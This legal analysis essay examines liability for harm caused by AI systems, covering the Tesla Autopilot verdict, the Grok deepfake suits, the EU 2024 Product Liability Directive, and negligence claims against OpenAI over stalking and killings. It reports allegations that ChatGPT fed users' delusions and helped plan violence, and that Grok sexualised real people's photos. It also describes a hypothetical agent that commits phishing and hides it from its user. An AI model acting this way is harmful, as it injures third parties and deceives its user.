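In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the verdict expands product liability into a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the car industry. But standard practice has never been a complete defence in American law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, the court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The Chamber's objection is stronger if the missing feature was untested or expensive, which the risk-utility test is supposed to examine.

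NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, so interest in the case extends well beyond carmakers. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. Their position may matter to people who have to rely on an attorney general to enforce an AI statute.

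### Sexualised images and the person who never asked for them

*St. Clair v. xAI* tests whether product liability applies to an image generator. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Musk's company xAI on 15 January 2026. She says that users of X, the social network, got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn her photographs into sexualised images, some of which depicted her as a minor. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

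MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists St. Clair's claims as defective design, manufacturing and marketing, negligence, and unjust enrichment. The manufacturing claim looks weak, since her complaint is largely that Grok did what users asked. The design claim is more promising. Victims of such deepfakes have usually been able to sue only the person who made the images, because Section 230 protects platforms, and Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* presents the claim against Grok's maker as a possible way around that. Under the New York test it describes, St. Clair has to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, and the jury weighs the product's usefulness against its danger.

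A photo-editing chatbot would be nearly as useful if it refused to undress real people. In January, xAI announced that Grok's account on X could no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This suggests that a restriction was feasible, though St. Clair says users found ways around it. Federal courts don't let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but they may admit evidence of the fix if the company denies that one was possible.

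St. Clair's injury is a harder problem because American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and her harm is humiliation and distress. She also claims for infliction of emotional distress, which fits that harm better but generally requires outrageous conduct, not just a bad design. A Senate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue for $150,000 or more when people knowingly produce or distribute such images. As Baldocchi describes it, the bill targets individuals, so St. Clair would still need another legal theory against the developer.

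So far the parties have argued about where the case should be heard. St. Clair had an X account, and X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, xAI moved her lawsuit from state to federal court on the day she filed it and sued her in Texas for breaking those terms. She answers that the terms govern her own use of X, not images that other people had Grok make of her. In January the New York judge refused her request for immediate orders against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). In July the court declined to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI was still defending its own Texas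 lawsuit in August, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

In San José, California, by contrast, a judge refused in September to pause a proposed class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that this suit also combines design and manufacturing defects with negligence, on behalf of everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in this way without consent. xAI argues that three of the four plaintiffs accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that the company can't show which of them saw what. The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be an X user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company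 Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. She alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood images of her, which never appeared on X.

Roe is a bystander in the same sense as Anna May Waters. St. Clair would be too if she had not once opened an account for an unrelated purpose. A company with hundreds of millions of account holders can object on the same ground to claims from much of the public. Whether the developer also owes a duty of care to a stranger whom its user sets out to harm is a separate negligence question.

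### The EU directive, from definitions to damage

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive on which Britain's Act is based. It covers products that first reach the market, or first go into use, after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue for earlier ones. (Read literally, neither directive covers a product first sold on 9 December itself, presumably by accident.)

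Article 4 lists software as a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Information is not a product, so courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from what it writes, much as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product for their own use, so Waymo would count as one in Europe even though it sells rides and keeps the cars.

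Article 5 gives a right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, whether or not they bought or used it. It therefore covers bystanders, whereas section 402A left open whether they could claim. Heirs can also claim, as can someone whom the law authorises to act for several injured people, which makes representative actions possible.

Article 6 limits the damage that counts to:

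- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A European in St. Clair's position could claim if a doctor certified that the images had made her ill, but not for the invasion of her privacy alone.

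Article 7 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the recitals refer to the expectations of the public at large, which includes bystanders. Judges must also consider foreseeable misuse and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

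### Disclosure and the burden of proof

Under Article 10, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence she needs, so Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. The court can require the company to compile new documents from its data and present them in an easily understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to hearings.

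Article 9 is as close as the directive comes to a duty to explain. A pedestrian injured by a car might use it to learn what the car's software detected and when. Someone who only wants to know why a system flagged her can't use it, because she has no damage to claim for.

A judge must presume that the product was defective in three situations: the company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A driverless car that mounts an empty pavement on a clear day has obviously malfunctioned, but one that brakes too late for a child stepping out between parked vehicles probably hasn't. If the law required that second car to record its operation and it couldn't, the judge would still presume it was defective. Once the claimant has established a defect, the judge also presumes that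 the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from it.

Article 10(4) could be the most important provision for AI. If the claimant has obtained disclosure but still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case because of its technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and she need not explain the AI system's characteristics to show why proof is hard. How much this lightens her burden depends on where she sues. In Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, "likely" is a real reduction. In Ireland, where a claimant ordinarily only has to show that her account is more probable than not, it may change very little.

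The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and Article 11 gives it several defences. It can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the cause was software within its control, including updates or a missing safety update. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This will probably be the most contested defence for AI developers, because even specialists often can't predict how a model will behave. But a developer that keeps updating a model keeps control of it, so research published years after the launch can count against the developer.

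Article 13 does not allow a court to reduce the manufacturer's liability because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. Under the directive, on the Miami jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensation, not a third of it, and would have had to pursue McGee for his share. It would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation.

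Article 15 of the new directive stops companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, and stops countries from capping it. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification restarts that period, and an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. A substantial modification could also bring an older chatbot under the new directive. A service launched in 2024 starts under the old rules, but a 2027 update could bring it under the new ones if the update makes the system more dangerous and changes its purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.

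### National laws on the eve of the deadline

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ten others had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. The other 16 had no public draft.

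Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a person generally can't enforce it directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured pedestrian would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, she may be able to sue the government for her loss.

The directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but the national drafts already differ. Sweden's draft treats the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the recitals say they do not. Lithuania's omits "medically recognised" before psychological harm, so it might cover distress without a diagnosis. Finland plans to use the directive's option to drop the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it, so a pedestrian's claim over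 an unpredictable model could succeed in Helsinki but fail in Stockholm.

### Deployers and lost jobs

Under Article 8, manufacturers can be liable, including those of defective components. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. If there is neither, the company that handles warehousing and dispatch is liable. A distributor is liable only if it can't name one of these, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. Article 8 does not list organisations that only use the product.

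Suppose a hospital buys software that monitors patients for sepsis. Nurses are tired of false alarms, so the hospital raises the alert threshold. A patient's infection goes unnoticed and she loses a foot. If the software performed as its maker said it would at that setting, she may have trouble proving it was defective. The hospital made the dangerous choice, but she can't sue it under the directive for using the software. She would have to prove fault under national law, without the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions.

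A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Choosing a setting that the maker provided will rarely qualify, because the maker will have foreseen it, but retraining the software for a purpose it was not meant for could. Building a tool in-house could also make the deployer a manufacturer, since the definition covers products made for one's own use, and the recitals count products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. A hospital that builds its own sepsis monitor therefore takes on strict liability that it would avoid by buying the same monitor. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault claims over AI easier, including those against deployers, but has withdrawn it.

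The limits on damage affect more people. Under the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If Derek Mobley had applied for his jobs in Europe and software had wrongly rejected him every time, he would have lost wages but suffered no damage that the directive recognises. The same goes for someone wrongly refused a loan or flat. If the rejections had made him clinically depressed, he would have a recognised injury, but he would still have to show that the software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and it is far from clear that an unfair ranking is unsafe in that sense. Even if he won, the directive would cover only losses that resulted from his illness, such as the cost of treatment, and not the wages he lost because he was rejected.

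## Do AI companies owe care to strangers harmed by their users?

Jane Doe's complaint against OpenAI is partly about how ChatGPT works, which product liability may cover. She also says the company learned her former boyfriend was dangerous and let him carry on. That part is about the company's own conduct, so it falls under negligence, and its weak point is whether OpenAI owed her a duty of care. American and English law both start from the position that nobody has to stop one stranger from hurting another.

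These claims are mostly available against developers, because the big chatbot companies run their own services and deal with users directly. A business that offers someone else's chatbot to its customers or patients could face the same claim. Negligence law can enforce a duty of safety, but it does not give anyone a right to an explanation.

### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect a patient's target

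An adult who watches a stranger walk towards the edge of a pier has no legal duty to shout. Under the second *Restatement of Torts*, people likewise have no duty to control another person's conduct to prevent violence, unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. Jailers have such a relationship with prisoners, and schools have one with their pupils.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists can owe a duty of care to people their patients threaten. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told a university psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him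 go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ruled out any further attempt to detain him. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he concludes, or by the standards of his profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to her. His relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though he had never met the victim. Reasonable care might mean warning her or calling the police, depending on the facts. The campus police were not liable because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

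California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court rejected the parents' claim that the county should have warned the police and local families, mainly because he had threatened no identifiable child. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Doe was identifiable, since she had reported her stalker to OpenAI by name. Pupils at a school that a gunman might attack are closer to the children in *Thompson*.

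No court has held that a chatbot company is in the same legal position as a therapist. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, has examined none of them and can't have anyone committed to a hospital. But it can read everything a user has typed, can end his access, and controls the chatbot's side of the conversation.

### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

A special relationship is needed only if the defendant merely failed to prevent the harm. Someone who creates a danger owes care to the people it threatens, even if a third person does the damage. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to whoever first reached a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 mph, and one of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest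 had prompted the race, even though it had no relationship with the dead man.

Doe's lawyers rely on a similar case, *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer told a driver to pull over in the middle of a freeway and a truck then hit the stopped car. The court held that the officer owed the people in the car a duty not to expose them to other drivers' foreseeable carelessness.

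The best precedent for a software company is probably *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have installed its patented feature that locks the app while someone is driving. A California appeals court found that such crashes were foreseeable but that Apple owed no duty, because the connection between the app's design and the crash was too remote and imposing a duty would reach too far.

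FaceTime did nothing to encourage the man to drive badly. The suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's replies fed a user's delusions or helped him plan, which is much closer to *Weirum*. They also allege that OpenAI failed to warn anyone, a claim that requires either a special relationship or proof that the company made the danger worse. Restoring a banned account falls somewhere in between. Doe treats it as negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend.

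### What Doe alleges and what the judge ordered

*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (Edelson PC, 2026), her request for emergency orders, alleges that an automated system at OpenAI flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and that the company shut it. When he appealed, it alleges, OpenAI upheld the ban, then reversed itself the next day and apologised to him for the inconvenience. Bloomberg Government reports that her complaint also alleges that the employee who called the ban a mistake had access to logs naming people the man was targeting.

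When Doe reported him that November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action. She says she heard nothing more. He later sent her and her family a death threat that ChatGPT had encoded for him. The promise might support a separate claim, because American law can hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective task they have taken on. Doe would normally have to show that she relied on the promise, for example by putting off a request for a protective order, or that the company's handling of her report increased the danger.

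Judge Kahn's order of 13 April, which kept the account locked and gave Doe's lawyers the logs, did not settle whether OpenAI owed her anything. California judges decide requests for such orders on a sliding scale, so the worse the threatened harm, the less the applicant must show about her chances at trial. The order also required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. Doe had asked for more, including notice to her if the man tried to log in and warnings to other possible victims and the police, but the reported terms of the order contain neither.

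There seems to be no published report of the hearing set for 6 May or of any later ruling, so it is unclear whether the judge extended the ban. Doe is also seeking punitive damages and, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, an order to stop ChatGPT from writing diagnosis-style analyses of people.

### Killings in Connecticut, British Columbia and Florida

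Suzanne Adams, 83, never used ChatGPT. Police say her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot told Soelberg that his mother was spying on him and agreed that she had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, describe it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. They also report that the chats Soelberg posted online include no specific conversation about killing her. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

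The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, is the case in which the company allegedly knew the most. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her account in June 2025 and that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

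The victims' lawsuits allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The suits also allege that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was responsible for the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. In his reported remarks, Kwon did not deny that the safety team had made the recommendation.

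The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether OpenAI owed any of these victims a duty of care. The rulings so far concern procedure. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a San Francisco court is handling the Adams case together with other suits, in a group that numbered twelve when the court ordered the coordination in February. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss that case because it overlaps with the Adams case.

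Seeborg refused, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design encouraged harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The company might also have known about one risk and not the other. A victim's family therefore can't simply rely on evidence that OpenAI knew some users were harming themselves to show that it knew of the danger to others.

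### OpenAI's defences

In its motion in the Florida case, OpenAI makes the traditional argument that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida is a good place to argue this, because an appeals court there refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty on psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). But Florida also recognises a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, so the widow's better argument is that ChatGPT's replies made an attack more likely, whatever the company knew about this user.

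The defence that the harm was unforeseeable is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the allegations are true, because employees who recommended calling the police had evidently foreseen some danger. In *Adams*, the estate may have no such evidence until it sees the full logs. It argues instead that OpenAI could foresee how a chatbot designed to agree with people would affect a paranoid user. That would mean a duty to design with care, which doesn't depend on OpenAI identifying Soelberg among its users.

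To prove causation, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Someone else's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The Tumbler Ridge families would still have to persuade a jury that a call to the police in June 2025 would have stopped an attack eight months later. Soelberg was already mentally unstable, as his mother's estate accepts, and OpenAI could argue that he would have attacked her anyway. Doe has the clearest evidence of causation, because ChatGPT wrote the reports that her stalker sent.

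In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs sued where the company is based and where it presumably decided not to call the police. British Columbia, whose interests OpenAI invokes, is itself suing in the California proceedings.

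The choice of court affects how much the families could recover, as well as convenience. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000, and British Columbia's Apology Act would stop the families from using Altman's letter to prove fault. No ruling on the motions seems to have been reported by early December.

**Free speech.** OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in the Florida case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's argument that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Two precedents support her. The radio station in *Weirum* also claimed First Amendment protection, and the court said the amendment does not permit physical injury merely because words caused it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of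 a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI will not concede that, and a court that treats ChatGPT's replies as protected speech might require proof of intent.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from material on weapons and explosives. Her ruling did not address duty, but CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling the chatbot's responses to a troubled self-described minor a "central issue" in the cases. If so, the litigation will concern ChatGPT's responses as much as the call OpenAI didn't make.

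### What a duty to warn would cost

Dangerous users are rare, so even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 5,000 are planning to attack somebody. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would produce 4,500 correct alarms and about 500,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Sending them all to the police would make the useful reports hard to find, and officers would visit people who had only been writing fiction or making dark jokes.

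Human review reduces false alarms, but reviewers misread things too. One chat on the Doe user's account was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which Doe's lawyers presented as a sign of violent planning. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, read the exhibits and thought the title more likely referred to the user's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy, though he admits in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that this is guesswork.

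Review also means that employees or contractors read private conversations. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI over this, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The company could therefore be sued both for reading users' chats and for failing to act on them.

Justice William Clark predicted in his *Tarasoff* dissent that a duty to warn would make patients afraid to confide in therapists, leaving dangerous patients untreated. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) offers some support. It compared American states that adopted mandatory duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that the laws raised homicides by 5%. This is only one study, homicide rates change for many reasons, and a chatbot that flatters delusions is not providing treatment. Still,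 some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and fewer of them would do so if it might call the police.

A court could reduce most of these drawbacks by imposing a duty only when a company's own reviewers have concluded that a user threatens someone. Justice Stanley Mosk wanted a similar rule for therapists in *Tarasoff*, making them liable for ignoring a danger they had recognised but not for failing to recognise one. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could meet this standard if they prove their account of the safety team's advice. But the rule would reward a company for not monitoring its users. OpenAI would have been less exposed to these suits if it had never built the system that flagged Van Rootselaar, so the rule probably needs a minimum duty to monitor as well.

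Telling the police is easier to reconcile with privacy law than telling the victim. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing what users write but lets them alert the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI had promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its referrals to the police, and Doe's lawyers argued that she was only asking for the same.

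A court order to cut off a user also raises a First Amendment objection. At the April hearing, OpenAI argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would be too broad, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. Volokh largely agrees. He argues that OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, but a court order to close one is a government restriction on someone's access to a means of communication, and the user was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justified where a court has found that the user committed a crime and is seriously unwell. Here, a criminal court had found the user incompetent to stand trial, but the state had dropped its charges over a procedural failure, so he had not been convicted.

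Judges routinely bar people from contacting their victims, usually after a short emergency period in which they hear only one side. A short ban on one account therefore looks defensible if the man gets a hearing soon after. Doe also requested a permanent ban from every OpenAI product, which would be much harder to defend.

### The UK's statement on AI harms

English law also generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from each other, unless they control the wrongdoer or have taken on responsibility for the victim. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervisors owed the yacht's owners a duty of care. But in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty in negligence to a woman who had called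 the emergency number before her former partner murdered her.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these principles to AI in a legal statement. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce is a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The statement covers unintentional harm caused with AI. It does not bind judges, but they will probably read it with respect because of Vos's position.

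The passage in Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) closest to Doe's case is about misuse. It reports that developers are unlikely to be liable for what bad actors do with their systems unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to when it should have. OpenAI clearly had the power to close the stalker's account, but the statement leaves courts to decide the hard question of when a company should use that power.

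Under the Taskforce's draft, developers and deployers are liable only if they were negligent, except under product liability law or for an employee's fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says the final statement largely keeps this position. An AI system is not a legal person, so a company can't be vicariously liable for it as it can for an employee. If a nurse carelessly relies on a bad AI reading, the hospital can be liable for the nurse. If nobody was careless, the patient needs another basis for a claim. The final statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. These could matter a great deal to patients and pupils.

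Negligence offers much less to a rejected applicant or tenant. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the draft says that a person can claim for purely financial loss only where the other party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to them, which usually involves a contract. An employer that has only received a CV probably hasn't done so. The final statement also leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI, two of the areas where people are most likely to want an explanation.

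### False statements about people

Defamation law has never required any relationship between the speaker and the person harmed. A stranger can sue whoever publishes a false and damaging statement about her to at least one other person. This makes defamation the easiest tort claim for someone who has never used an AI system, if the harm is to her reputation.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but not Wolf River, which says customers cancelled contracts after reading the summary. Google both developed and deployed the system, and Wolf River doesn't need to prove that anyone misused it. The court had not ruled on the merits by the end of 2025.

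Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, lost an earlier case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. He had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, attributes the win partly to the company's warnings that ChatGPT makes things up and to signs in the conversation that should have alerted any reasonable reader. The journalist had not believed the claim. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

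Wolf River's case looks stronger, because its customers allegedly believed what they read. A private person or small business generally has to prove only negligence. A company that keeps displaying a false statement after the subject complained will struggle to show that it took care.

English defamation law is more favourable to claimants on fault because they don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show serious harm to their reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss. According to the UK statement, a person who counts as the publisher of an AI system's defamatory output can be liable for it, and a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it can be liable for the chatbot's false statements. The deployer is therefore a natural defendant in the chatbot case.

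Doe calls the reports about her defamatory, but defamation is not among her six claims. ChatGPT wrote the reports for the man who requested them, who already believed what they said, and he, not OpenAI, sent them to other people. OpenAI could argue that the scores in the reports are opinions, which the law generally protects, but one report also stated as fact that she had lied.

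## Should developers pay for AI harm even without fault?

The suits against OpenAI all accuse the company of doing something wrong. But an AI system can also hurt an outsider when its user neither intended harm nor had reason to expect it, and the victim can't say what the developer should have done differently. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities because that is the easiest way to make money, and it hides this so well that even a careful user wouldn't notice.

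The victims have no good claim against the user, because he wasn't careless, and they can't sue the agent itself. To recover from the developer in negligence, they have to identify a precaution it should have taken that would have prevented the thefts. A 2025 California law stops defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. The American proposals target developers rather than deployers, and would create a safety duty but no duty to explain.

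### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to people on foot or whether he should have bought a lighter car. In his *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), he predicts that courts will likewise ask whether an AI developer used the established safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the system at all. He expects those techniques to be inadequate for powerful systems, so a developer could use all of them, hurt people and owe them no compensation.

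Suppose a developer could prevent $80 million of harm to outsiders by spending $50 million on a kind of testing that none of its competitors do. In principle, skipping the testing is negligent because the testing costs less than the harm. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find negligence even when the whole industry skips a precaution. But victims can't base a claim on the missing testing unless they know about it, and perhaps only the developer's engineers do. Under strict liability, the developer pays the $80 million if it skips the testing, so it has a reason to test even if the victims never learn that the testing was possible.

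The argument is strongest for people who don't use the system. A user who gets hurt can switch to a competitor, so developers have some reason to protect their users. The victims of the phishing emails were never customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Weil also thinks liability suits AI because experts disagree so much about its dangers. Legislators must agree on how dangerous AI is before they write safety rules, whereas a liability rule costs developers little if AI turns out to be as safe as optimists expect.

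American law already imposes strict liability for activities it considers abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

### The case for keeping negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the costs of their models but capture only part of the benefits. Suppose a chatbot's answers about safe doses of medicine earn its developer $10 million a year, save the public $100 million that the developer can't charge for, and cause $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The public is better off with the answers, but a strictly liable developer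 loses $20 million a year on them and will probably make the chatbot refuse such questions.

Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about whether its system should answer questions about doses, because the developer would still lose money on that feature. He is right, and legislators are unlikely to create a subsidy for each useful answer. But the person harmed by a wrong dose is usually the one who asked, and a rule that protects only people who don't use the system would not cover those cases.

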